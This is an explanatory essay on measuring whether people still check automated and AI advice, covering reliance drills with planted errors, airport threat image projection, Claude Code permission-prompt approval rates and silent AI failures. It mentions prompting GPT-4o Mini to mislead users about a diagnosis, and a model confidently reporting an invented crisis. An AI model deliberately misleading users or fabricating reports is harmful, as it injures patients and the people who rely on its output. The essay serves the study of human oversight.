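When an aid is rarely wrong, it takes a long time to establish that a catch rate has fallen. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 40%, we would need about 40 errors from before the change and 40 from after it. If an inspector handles 1,000 recommendations a month and 0.5% are wrong, we would need eight months of records from before the change and eight from after it.

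A log of how often an operator opens the source data shows a change in reliance much faster. If she used to open the image for every recommendation and now does so for only four in seven, one day's log of 50 recommendations will contain about 21 that she accepted without looking. Checking is a leading indicator because it can fall months before anyone misses an error that matters. The checking rate also roughly limits the catch rate. If she chooses which images to open without regard to risk, she can catch at most 57% of errors, apart from any she overrides by luck. An operator who can tell which recommendations are doubtful may catch many more while opening just as few images.

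An operator may open an image without looking at it, especially if her employer counts how many she opens. Inspection time gives some indication of whether she looked, and an eye tracker gives a better one because it records whether her gaze reaches the part of the image where a crack would be. Neither measure is conclusive. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who saw only a recommendation averaged 28.9 seconds per puzzle and people who explored the evidence without a recommendation averaged 48.5, with no significant difference in accuracy. An operator who has lost vigilance may also look straight at a crack and not see it.

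The override rate takes no extra work to collect, and it changes a lot when the operator's criterion changes. In the learning example, the share of right advice that she overrides falls from 10% to 0.5%, which would be obvious within a week. But the rate alone does not show whether her criterion or her sensitivity has changed, so it is most useful as a reason to look at the other measures.

Operators can also estimate the aid's reliability. A supervisor might ask the inspector how many of the next 1,000 recommendations she expects to be wrong, then compare her answer with an audit. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines how the sensitivity and calibration of such estimates change as people gain experience with an aid and as its errors become more or less conspicuous. Estimates are sensitive if they rise and fall with the aid's true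 reliability, and calibrated if they match it. An operator could correctly judge one aid to be more reliable than another and still greatly underestimate how many errors both make.

This question helps to separate the explanations. If the inspector expects 5% of the advice to be wrong but has stopped opening the images, she hasn't been misled about the aid, and telling her its error rate will probably not help. Telling her might help if she expects one error in 10,000. But questions can change the behaviour they are meant to measure. In another experiment in the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues asked people to report irregularities in an automated task, but not after every block, so that people would not start looking for them.

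### Approvals of AI agents

Some of the largest records of people checking automated output come from software development. Claude Code, a tool from the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs code on a user's computer and can ask for permission before each action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says these requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

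New users let the tool run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions do so in over 40%, according to Anthropic figures reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupt the tool more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that new users seldom need to interrupt because they approve each step, whereas experienced users let the tool work and step in when something goes wrong.

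That may be right, but the figures would look the same if experienced users had become less careful and interrupted mostly when the tool was visibly off course. The experienced users may also have been more trusting from the start, because people who disliked the tool may have quit long before their 750th session. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic's text, as reproduced by The Greek Courier, 2026) adds that manual approval is the default setting, so part of the change may come from users adjusting the product to suit a preference they already had.

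Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review them badly. The approval rate would be sensible if 97% of the actions were safe, and Anthropic accepts that most probably were. The rate also covers only the prompts that users still see. About 62% of users have at some point turned off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are instructions that run directly on the computer.

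Anthropic also reports an experiment that comes closer to measuring a decline. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, once per session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time overall. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Checking appears to have fallen sharply within a single session, but Anthropic does not say whether the dangerous command's position was random. If it was not, testers who approved everything quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, and they would have been careless at the beginning too. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose.

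We also can't tell from the fall what changed, because Anthropic doesn't say how often the testers rejected safe commands. Suppose they rejected 3% of them early on, as users do with prompts in general, which would put their d′ at about 0.9. If they still rejected 3% after 50 prompts, d′ had fallen to about 0.2 and they could barely tell dangerous commands from safe ones, probably because many had stopped reading. If they rejected only 0.5%, d′ had not changed and they had become more reluctant to reject commands.

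### Code review under a growing load

Human reviewers at software companies also check code that AI tools write. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a company whose chief technology officer had told its engineers to double their output with AI. They analysed 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before the company adopts them. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored.

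The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level and the number of reviewers to 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Approvals without a comment stayed at about 50%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

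The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. We would expect this if reviewers had a fixed amount of time for careful reading and more and more code to read, whatever they thought of its quality. It doesn't necessarily mean that they had grown complacent about AI-written code. They may also have left some of the checking to the automated reviewers. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that a growing volume of code may itself lead developers to use AI for reviewing.

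The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They also point out that this measure misses many defects, and that reversals become a smaller share as the total grows. Unnoticed defects lead to no reversals, so the share could stay flat because the code was good or because fewer people were reading it. A silent approval also does not show whether anyone read the code.

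## Testing operators with planted errors

When an automated aid is rarely wrong, an inspector may take months to see enough errors for a useful estimate of the share she catches. An organisation can get an estimate sooner by making some of the advice wrong on purpose. Because it knows which recommendations it altered, it can count how many of them she caught without establishing the truth about thousands of cases.

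Hunter and colleagues call such an exercise a reliance drill. It resembles a phishing simulation, in which a firm sends its own staff fake scam emails. Their main example is a doctor who uses a language model to draft replies to patients' emails. She can change a draft before sending it, but on a busy day she may not read it carefully. Clinics already use such drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of them from 2023 to 2025, including some live pilots.

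### A drill, step by step

The organisation first decides what kind of mistake to plant. Under Hunter and colleagues' definition, an operator over-relies on advice only if she would have done better without it, so the mistake must be one that a competent operator would catch if she checked. In emails to patients, accuracy matters more than small gains in speed, and doctors' own advice is generally reliable, so any mistake that could harm a patient's health is suitable. Where speed matters more, somebody has to judge how bad a mistake must be to outweigh the time saved. If nobody can judge this, Hunter and colleagues suggest planting mistakes of varying severity and seeing which ones operators miss.

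The planted mistakes should also resemble the aid's real ones. When Lijo tested an AI reviewer on financial drafts, he altered figures in five ways, such as transposing digits or using another company's number. A clinic could compile a similar list from doctors' corrections to past drafts, though the list would leave out any kind of mistake that nobody has noticed.

Staff can write the mistakes by hand or use a hidden instruction to make the language model produce them. Hunter and colleagues told GPT-4o Mini to mislead the user as convincingly as possible, then asked it about a patient with a heart sound that indicates a hole between the heart's upper chambers. The model named a narrowed aortic valve instead and added a short explanation. Using a hidden instruction is fast, but a mistake designed to persuade may be harder to catch than one the model makes by accident.

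Hunter and colleagues suggest planting a mistake in about one email in 1,000. The altered drafts are mixed in with the ordinary ones, and the doctor doesn't know when one will appear. If she tries to send one with the mistake still in it, the software must stop it. Hunter and colleagues would block all her outgoing emails during the drill, which does little harm because most of them aren't urgent. Investigators then check that no faulty advice got through.

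In Hunter and colleagues' version, an operator passes if she reports every planted mistake, so a doctor who reported every draft as wrong would always pass. A proper score also needs the doctor's needless override rate, so a second doctor has to review a sample of unaltered drafts and count how often the first rejected sound advice. The score should also depend on whether the planted mistake is still in the text the doctor tries to send, not just on whether she edited the draft. In the live pilots, clinicians had to edit nearly every draft before sending it, and a doctor can shorten a reply and soften its tone while leaving a wrong dose in place.

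Finally, investigators tell the doctor what they did. Hunter and colleagues want this debriefing to explain that the model can also detect illnesses she might overlook, so that she doesn't decide to reject all its advice. They would give a warning for a first failure and a training course for repeated ones. If many doctors fail, the organisation should change the system, for example by adding fail-safes or, in extreme cases, withdrawing the aid.

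### Realism and risk

A drill is most realistic when it interrupts ordinary work without warning, but safest in a separate training environment. Hunter and colleagues would base the choice on how confident the investigator is of stopping the drill before it does harm. That confidence should be low when decisions are rushed, open-ended or irreversible. Hunter and colleagues rule out live drills in nuclear command and control, where it is never safe for an aid to mislead its user.

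Many workplaces fall between these extremes. A hospital doctor may move from routine paperwork to an emergency within minutes, so Hunter and colleagues suggest that a manager secretly time the drills to avoid emergencies, or that some doctors be allowed to suspend the drills. Both precautions are sensible, but they remove the busiest hours from the test. If doctors check least when they are busiest, the measured catch rate will be too high.

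### Planted threats in baggage screening

Threat image projection is probably the longest-running practice of this kind. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, say that many countries require it. Real threats are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no feedback on whether they can find one. The software records the share of planted threats that each screener detects. At many airports, EU rules require a screener who falls below a minimum detection rate to take remedial training and pass a test before returning to work.

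Airport screening shows how planting works in practice. At the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners caught 88% of the planted threats, and earlier studies found rates of about 80% to 90%. The screeners were looking for weapons, not errors in automated advice, so these results don't show how people treat an aid.

These figures mean less if screeners can recognise a planted image. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 images from the airport's machines. The screeners saw an artefact in 24% of the images, such as a gun that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. They saw an unrealistic scenario in 26%, such as a weapon where no terrorist would hide it. In total, 34% of the images had at least one of these flaws. The flaws were mostly in images of loose items in trays, 65% of which were flawed, compared with 8% of images of bags.

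Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the method still serves its purpose, and a rough calculation supports them. Even if screeners had caught every flawed image because of its flaw, they would have caught about 82% of the others. The raters were also looking for artefacts, after an hour's introduction to them. When asked beforehand whether each image looked artificial in general, they said yes for only 14%. A greater worry is that screeners whose jobs depend on the score may learn to look for signs of planting instead of weapons.

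Reusing planted errors would suit other workplaces. The software at this airport uses each stored threat about 376 times a year on average, so investigators can calculate how often screeners miss it. They could then allow for difficulty when comparing two screeners if one happened to get harder images. A weakness is that the official score covers only detected threats, so a screener who sent every bag for a search would get 100%.

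### How many planted errors a test needs

Suppose a doctor handles 12,000 emails a year. At one planted error per 1,000, she meets 12 in a year. If she catches all 12, her observed miss rate is zero, but a doctor who misses 22% of errors also has a 5% chance of catching 12 in a row (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). With n errors, all caught, the upper limit on the true miss rate at 95% confidence is

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

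which is 22% for n = 12. To show that her miss rate is below 5%, she would have to catch 59 in a row, which would take nearly five years.

If a doctor catches 9 of the 12 errors planted over a year, her true catch rate could be anywhere from 43% to 95%. A pass mark of 100% is hard to defend, because a doctor who catches 90% of errors has only a 28% chance of catching all 12. A doctor who catches only half of all errors has an even chance of passing a single drill.

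Measuring a change takes more errors still. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from p₁ to p₂, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of planted errors needed in each period is

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p is the average of p₁ and p₂. For a fall from 70% to 40%, n is 42.

| Fall in catch rate | Planted errors needed in each period |
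|---|---|
| 70% to 40% | 42 |
| 70% to 55% | 163 |
| 70% to 60% | 356 |

Our doctor would need three and a half years to encounter 42 planted errors, and another three and a half to encounter 42 more. At this rate, reliance drills can only show a decline in one person's checking far too late to be useful.

A test can get more information from each planted error by asking operators how much they doubt the advice. Dong and colleagues used a scale of agreement in the EduPanel study, and a planted error received lower agreement than a correct score 77% of the time. This corresponds to a d′ of about 1.0, close to the 1.1 calculated from catches and needless overrides alone. A scale would also show when an operator has slipped from firm disagreement to mild doubt while still catching the same errors. But doctors don't normally rate every draft, and having to do so might make them read more carefully.

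### Pooling the results of many operators

A clinic with 50 such doctors plants 600 errors a year, or 50 a month. That is enough to detect a fall in the catch rate from 70% to 40% by comparing one month with another, but the result describes the doctors as a group. If the rate falls from 70% to 60%, every doctor may have become slightly less careful, or one in seven may have stopped checking while the rest haven't changed (70% × 6/7 = 60%). The clinic should probably reduce everyone's workload in the first case and talk to the seven doctors who stopped checking in the second.

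Individual scores can help tell these apart, even though each is imprecise. If every doctor really catches 70% of errors, fewer than one in 100 will catch four or fewer out of 12. A doctor who no longer reads the drafts will almost certainly do that badly. So twelve planted errors are enough to identify someone who has stopped checking, but far too few to rank the others.

Pooled results also look more precise than they are. Suppose half of the doctors catch 80% of errors and the other half catch 60%. Two errors given to the same doctor then tell us less about doctors in general than two errors given to different doctors. Differences between doctors account for about 4.8% of the variation in whether an error is caught, so the effective number of errors is

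600 ÷ [1 + (12 − 1) × 0.048] ≈ 390

With larger differences between doctors, the number would be smaller.

### Planting errors changes how people check

Planting errors makes them more common, and an operator who knows this should override more readily. The ideal operator from the learning example has a d′ of 1.8, and for her a missed error is ten times as bad as a needless override. Her aid's real error rate is 0.5%, and she handles 1,000 recommendations a month. The table shows what she should do if she knows the total error rate.

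| Planted errors added | Ideal catch rate | Ideal needless override rate | Time to meet 42 planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 0.5% | Not applicable |
| 0.1% | 25% | 0.7% | 42 months |
| 0.5% | 35% | 1.5% | 8 months |
| 2% | 56% | 4.9% | 2 months |

An organisation that planted errors at a rate of 2% would report a catch rate of 56% for someone who catches 22% when nobody is testing her. Her d′ is the same in every row, so the test would measure her sensitivity correctly but not her usual criterion. The planted errors would also make her real work worse, because in every 1,000 recommendations she would catch between one and two more of the five real errors but make about 42 more needless overrides.

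Real operators seldom know the exact error rate, but several experiments suggest that they respond to it. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people were given an AI that drew diagrams and made errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of cases. People who saw more errors used the AI less. Errors on easy tasks did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones, so an organisation may not be able to prevent this drop in use by planting only subtle mistakes. However, the experiment measured use of the AI, and people who use an aid less do not necessarily check it better.

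Harvard D3, a research institute, describes a field experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 recruiters each review 44 résumés. Recruiters who knew that their AI was about 75% accurate did better than those who knew it was about 85% accurate, because they were less likely to select the recommended candidate automatically. Their alertness therefore depended at least partly on what they had heard about the AI, rather than only on the errors they met. Lijo found the same tendency in an AI reviewer. When he told it that 3% of drafts contained an error, although 30% did, it looked up about seven fewer figures per draft.

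### Rare targets

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) cites papers by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reporting that people often miss rare items in visual searches (2005) and that newly trained airport screeners do too (2013). *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes two image-labelling studies in which people missed fewer targets and raised more false alarms as targets became more common. In one study, individuals missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of images contained one.

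Because misses fall as false alarms rise, the main change seems to be in the criterion. This is partly what an ideal operator would do, as with the 22% and the 56% above. But she would also consider how serious a missed target would be, and people may not get the balance right.

Asking several people doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If three people each miss 55% of rare targets and the majority decides, the group will miss about 57%, assuming their mistakes are independent. Consistent with this, groups in the labelling studies generally did better than individuals, but not on misses when targets were rarest or on false alarms when targets were most common.

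In airport screening, the effect of planted threats on behaviour is probably an advantage. Screeners see more threats, so they should become more willing to stop a bag, and a missed bomb is much worse than a needless search. The benefit extends to real weapons only if screeners can't tell them from planted ones.

### Exposure to failures during training

Even a single error by an automated aid can change how an operator checks its advice. The best-known evidence comes from Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), whose study is summarised in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012). Participants supervised a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults and suggested what to do. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of them followed it. Those who did had generally not verified the aid's diagnoses properly, and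 this tendency was stronger among participants who had never seen the aid fail, for example during training.

This simulation measures checking unusually well. In the 2012 version, participants had to inspect two to four readings to verify the diagnosis of most faults, and each reading was hidden until they clicked to open it for 10 seconds. The log therefore shows whether they looked at every reading they needed. Manzey and colleagues found in their second experiment that a failure of the aid had a stronger effect than a period of reliable service. One planted error could therefore undo much of the change in checking the organisation wants to measure.

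Exercises about an aid's failures don't always help. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) had 234 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, and tested an exercise in which participants debugged the AI. The exercise didn't improve their estimates of the AI's performance or make their reliance on it more appropriate. Learning that an aid can fail may help only when people have some way of checking it. In the life-support simulation, operators could detect a wrong diagnosis from the readings, but unaided people can hardly tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones.

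### Designs that reduce the problem

The simplest remedy is to plant errors rarely relative to the real error rate. Adding planted errors at a rate of 0.1% to a real error rate of 0.5% raises the ideal catch rate only from 22% to 25%. But if only one recommendation in 10,000 is really wrong, planting one error per 1,000 makes errors eleven times as common.

Another option is to count only each operator's first planted error, before she can learn from the test. The clinic could randomly divide its doctors into two groups, plant one error for each doctor in the first group in January, and do the same for the second group in June. Testing would then be an unlikely explanation for a fall in the catch rate. The design needs 42 doctors in each group to detect a fall from 70% to 40%, and they must not tell their colleagues about the planted errors. It cannot show which doctors have changed, because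 each is tested only once.

Simulator sessions can present many more errors in much less time. In one experiment in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, 124 certified screeners each judged 128 bag images, half of which contained a prohibited item. Each screener thus had 64 chances of a hit and 64 of a false alarm, enough for a fair estimate of d′. But no screener at work expects a prohibited item in every second bag, and these screeners knew they were being tested. Such a session measures how well people can detect a threat when they are trying, but it provides little evidence of how hard they try on an ordinary shift.

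An organisation can measure how much a live test changes behaviour by comparing months with planted errors to months without them. It cannot calculate a catch rate for the months without planted errors, but it can record how often doctors open the patient's file. If a doctor opens the file for 80% of drafts in months with planted errors and 50% in months without, her catch rate in the drills overstates how well she checks the rest of the time. The organisation should choose the months at random and keep them secret, because a doctor who knows that no drills are running may relax.

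The trial that Hunter and colleagues propose for medical students could also show how drills change behaviour. The students would answer 50 to 100 difficult multiple-choice questions in an hour. One group would have no advice, one would have an AI's advice, and a drill group would get deliberately wrong advice on one or two unscored questions and then learn how they had done. Comparing the drill group with the group that had ordinary advice would show whether a drill reduces over-reliance or makes people reject good advice. An optional fourth group would meet the planted errors without any feedback, to separate the effect of the error from the effect of being told about it. Hunter and colleagues report no results, and nobody appears to have published a trial of reliance drills since.

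### Consent, morale and safety

One objection to drills is that they deceive people at work. An organisation can partly address this by telling staff that drills take place, but not when. This may raise the catch rate, since operators who expect planted errors have a reason to check more. If the drills are permanent, the higher rate is how these operators normally perform, and the organisation can reasonably count it as a benefit. But if the drills are only a short test, the warning may make the catch rate higher than it is the rest of the year. Drills can also affect patients, because blocking a doctor's emails delays replies to them.

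Hunter and colleagues accept that drills could make staff anxious, since a trick might come at any moment, and they want investigators to monitor morale and mental health. Some staff might also switch to AI tools that their employer cannot monitor. Light penalties should help reduce both risks, as should using pooled results wherever the question concerns the whole clinic. Pooling also avoids punishing doctors for chance differences in a score out of 12. Drills may even appeal to operators who otherwise never learn whether they were right. Riz à Porta and colleagues cite evidence that feedback on performance improves motivation.

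The most serious objection is safety, because a planted error that isn't intercepted becomes a real one. Blocking the email prevents this if the block works, but a doctor who learns that the software stops dangerous emails during drills may start to rely on it at other times, when it doesn't. Investigators should therefore make clear in the debriefing that nothing would have stopped a real mistake. An organisation that cannot reliably intercept the error should use a simulator, even though it is less realistic.

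### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) summarises the requirement as saying that overseers should understand what the system can and cannot do, remain aware of their own tendency towards automation bias, and be able to override the system's output. These duties do not apply yet, because an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 or August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

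Overseers who know about automation bias may still miss errors. A company could tick a box for having lectured every overseer on the subject, even if none of them ever opens the source data. Langer and colleagues expect tests of compliance to range from checklists of this kind to experiments in which overseers monitor a system for a set time while investigators record whether they detect and override wrong outputs. Checklists are cheap but may not show whether oversight works. Experiments can show that, but they need expert staff, their results may not apply to other workplaces, and nobody knows how often to repeat them. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment if the result is unclear.

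Planted errors would suit such an experiment, but they test only part of oversight. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe three increasingly demanding forms of effective oversight: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and working with it so that the two together do better than either alone. The share of planted errors that operators catch measures the second form. The third also requires operators to accept good advice, so a test of it must count needless overrides as well.

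The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends several of these methods. It presents threat image projection as a way to keep overseers alert and advises that their training include examples of the system's failures. It also recommends regular external audits of how far operators depend on automated decisions. Its example is an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. That agreement rate would be alarming if the system were wrong in 20% of cases but unremarkable if it were wrong in 5%. An auditor could plant errors in a simulator to find out whether officers override the system when it is wrong.

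## Silent failures that show only in the output

An inspector often learns of a failure in her aid from a sign other than its advice, such as a blank screen or a warning light. When a wrong recommendation is the only sign, she has to judge the recommendation itself to discover the failure. Such failures are hard to test for because ordinary records don't show that they happened.

### Where a failure shows

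*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. In our factory, a camera photographs each part, and software measures any marks in the image and recommends releasing or holding the part. The aid therefore covers the first three stages, and the inspector controls the fourth.

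If the camera fails, the screen goes black and the inspector knows at once that she can't use the recommendation. If the lamp dims and the software detects it, the software shows a warning. She may not know which recommendations are affected, but she knows that she should look more carefully. In a third case, the image is sharp and every status light is green, but the aid recommends releasing a cracked part, with a stated confidence of 98% and a fluent explanation that the mark is a harmless scratch. This recommendation looks just like the correct ones, so she can discover the error only by examining the part itself.

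The third case has no established name. "Silent output-stage failure" can serve as a working term for a failure with no alert, in which the inputs and status displays look normal and only the advice is wrong. The term describes where the failure shows, regardless of where it began. The software may have overlooked the crack, or measured it correctly and then applied the wrong rule. Chen, Wang and He (2026) draw a similar distinction for automated cars, which may fail to detect a hazard or may plan a path that conflicts with it. In both cases the car keeps driving and does not ask the driver to take over.

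The four stages help us locate a failure, but they may not help us much to predict how people will respond to it. In an exchange with the researcher Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that such models may not describe what operators do in complex systems.

### Silent failures in recent AI systems

Studies from 2026 suggest that AI systems often fail without any alert, though how each study selected its cases limits what we can conclude. The largest, *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), used an AI model to label 100,000 conversations that people had with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. The model found some kind of failure in 63% of them. In 79% of these failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong.

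Users may still have noticed a failure that is invisible in this sense. The most common pattern was a user leaving abruptly, and that user may have seen the error. In 63% of the conversations, the user wrote only one message, so there was no later message in which to complain. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the share of failures that were invisible fell to 50%.

Four newer models also answered 2,000 of the single messages. They failed much less often, but most of their failures were still invisible. This was almost inevitable, because the original users never saw the new answers and so could not object to them.

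*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 incidents in a personal-assistant system that runs about 40 scheduled jobs with language models. In one of them, a logging bug saved an error page where the system expected news. The model turned the page into a confident analysis of an invented crisis at the software platform Hugging Face and sent it to the user as a routine digest. The incidents went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, while nearly all of the system's automated checks reported that it was healthy. Wu found that 67 of these checks had been testing nothing for months.

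People found about 70% of the failures in Wu's study by reading the output and noticing that something was wrong. That figure covers only failures that somebody found, so it doesn't measure how often readers catch such errors. Wu included only silent incidents, all from one system, so the study can't show how common silent failures are.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) has a broader but small sample of 36 public incidents. It classifies 53% of them as silent, meaning that people discovered them only weeks or months later through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. With so few incidents, the margin of error would be about 16 percentage points either way even for a random sample. This sample isn't random, because a silent failure becomes public only after somebody notices it, usually because it has done harm. Bajaj's examples also include systems that most people wouldn't call AI,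 such as Horizon, the UK Post Office's accounting system, whose false discrepancies led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 sub-postmasters.

None of these studies counted how many errors people accepted, so they don't provide a catch rate. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured detection, but by AI agents rather than people. Kraishan made the agents' software tools fail and recorded whether the agents treated the result as a problem. They did so in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an error message and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of trials with no introduced fault. These rates give a d′ of about 2.0 for error messages and 0.8 for plausible wrong values. Telling the agents to check each result made no difference. Some of them may have had nothing to check the wrong values against, in which case more care could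 not have helped.

### Errors that nobody reports

If an alarm goes off, the log shows when the aid failed. A silent failure leaves no such record, so an organisation has to find out which outputs were wrong before it can calculate how many the operator caught. It will be tempted to rely on the errors it already knows about.

In month 8, the inspector from the signal detection example overrode 20 of 50 wrong recommendations and 19 of 950 right ones. She accepted the other 961, of which 30 were wrong. Suppose customers later complain about 5 of these 30 parts. The factory then knows of 25 errors, 20 she caught and 5 she missed. It calculates a catch rate of 80%, although her true rate is 40%.

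The fewer complaints the factory receives, the better she appears to be:

| Missed errors that complaints reveal, of 30 | Apparent catch rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 40% |
| 15 | 57% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 0 | 100% |

Missing labels also hide much of the decline. In month 1 the operator caught 35 errors and missed 15, a true catch rate of 70%. In month 2 her true catch rate fell to 40%. If complaints reveal one in six missed errors, her apparent catch rate falls only from 93% to 80%.

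The remedy is to audit a random sample of the outputs she accepted. If the factory thoroughly tests 200 of the 961 parts, it should find about 6 that she ought to have held back. We can then estimate how many errors she missed:

missed errors = wrong outputs in the audit × (outputs accepted ÷ outputs audited)

This gives 6 × 961 ÷ 200, or about 29 missed errors. With the 20 errors she caught, the total is 49, and the estimated catch rate is 20 ÷ 49, or 41%. The estimate is imprecise, because 6 wrong outputs in 200 are compatible with a catch rate from about 25% to 60%, but that whole range is below the 80% estimated from complaints. The factory also has to test the 39 parts on which she overrode the aid to find out which overrides were correct.

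Auditors must choose the sample at random, because if they choose parts that look doubtful, they will find more errors per part but can't scale the result up to all 961. If the log shows which images the inspector opened, they can make the audit more efficient by testing a larger share of the parts whose images she left unopened. They must still choose at random within each group and scale up each group separately.

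Auditors can also be wrong. If they miss a third of the wrong outputs, they will find 4 instead of 6, and the estimated catch rate rises to 51%. If they find all 6 but also mark 1% of the correct outputs as wrong, they will report about 8, and the estimate falls to 34%. Even a low rate of false findings matters because the sample contains about 194 correct outputs. Auditors should therefore use a better method than the inspector's, such as an ultrasound test, rather than look at the same image again.

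Silent failures also deprive operators of feedback. An alarm shows an operator that the aid can fail, and she may check it more carefully for a while. But if she accepts the wrong output of a silent failure, she has no reason to change how much she relies on the aid. A test of silent failures should withhold the correct answers until it is over, or it will give operators feedback that they don't get at work.

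### Whether the operator could have known

When the advice looks normal, operators can notice an error only if the advice conflicts with information from outside the aid. The inspector has the image of the part, a doctor might have the patient's chart, and a lawyer might have a database for looking up the cases a brief cites.

Suppose wrong outputs look exactly like right ones, and an operator has no other way to tell them apart. However carefully she reads them, she will override both equally often, so her sensitivity (d′) will be 0. If she becomes more suspicious, she will catch more errors but reject right advice at the same higher rate. Neither vigilance training nor a penalty for missing errors would help her distinguish wrong outputs from right ones.

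Bajaj makes a related distinction for software that monitors AI systems. A failure is structurally undetectable if no use of the available signals could reveal it, and incidentally undetectable if a check could reveal it but nobody has set one up. The distinction also applies to people. When lawyers file a brief with invented citations, the failure is only incidentally undetectable, because they could look up the cases. A crack inside a part is structurally undetectable to an inspector who sees only the part's surface.

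A test therefore has to record whether the operator had independent information and whether she looked at it. Suppose an investigator plants 40 errors among the recommendations an aid gives an inspector. Ten concern cracks inside the metal, which the image doesn't show, and 30 concern cracks on the surface. The inspector opens the image for 18 of these 30 and overrides the aid on 12.

| Share of planted errors that she overrides | Result |
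|---|---|
| Of all 40 | 30% |
| Of the 30 that she could have detected | 40% |
| Of the 18 for which she opened the image | 67% |

If we ignore overrides by luck, the catch rate is the product of three shares:

catch rate = share with a detectable conflict × share of those she looked at × share of those she overrode

Here the catch rate is 75% × 60% × 67% = 30%. Each share suggests a different remedy, so the factory needs all three to decide where to begin. It could improve the first by giving her an ultrasound image, and the second by giving her more time or making the images quicker to open. For the third, it would need to find out whether she failed to see the crack or saw it and let it pass, perhaps by asking her to mark anything doubtful.

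An investigator can find out which planted errors are detectable by giving the cases to a few experts who have the same information as the operator but are told that something is wrong. If none of them can find an error, it doesn't belong in a test of the operator's checking, though it may still be useful in a test of the workplace, since the organisation needs to know which failures its staff cannot catch.

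Information that the aid supplies is not an independent check on its advice, even when it looks like evidence. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, doctors gave in to wrong advice far more often when the aid's citations seemed to support it. A nurse who checks a recommended dose against the patient's weight on the aid's screen will miss the error if the aid has recorded the wrong weight. To catch it, she would have to look at the original chart or weigh the patient.

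*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026) uses the term "weak automation bias" for following a system's cues, or its silence, without consulting other information. Operators have to look for that information themselves, because a silent failure does not alert them. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, warns in its guidance on automation that users cannot stay aware of a system's state passively, and it recommends giving them an active role.

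### Planted errors that look like ordinary advice

A planted error can stand in for a silent failure only if nothing in its wording or presentation reveals that it was planted. Suppose an operator has no independent information and overrides 2% of correct advice. Suppose also that 30% of the planted errors contain an odd phrase, and that she overrides all of those and 2% of the rest. Her catch rate is then 31% and her d′ is about 1.6. She would catch only 2% of real errors, which lack the phrase, so the test makes her look fairly good at recognising errors when she can't tell them from correct advice.

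Stated confidence can also give errors away. If the aid usually states 95% to 99% confidence but states 80% for the planted errors, an operator can pass the test just by reading that number. For a silent failure, planted errors should have the same range of stated confidence as correct advice. If an audit shows that the aid's real errors tend to have lower stated confidence, then confidence is a genuine cue, and a separate test could measure whether operators use it.

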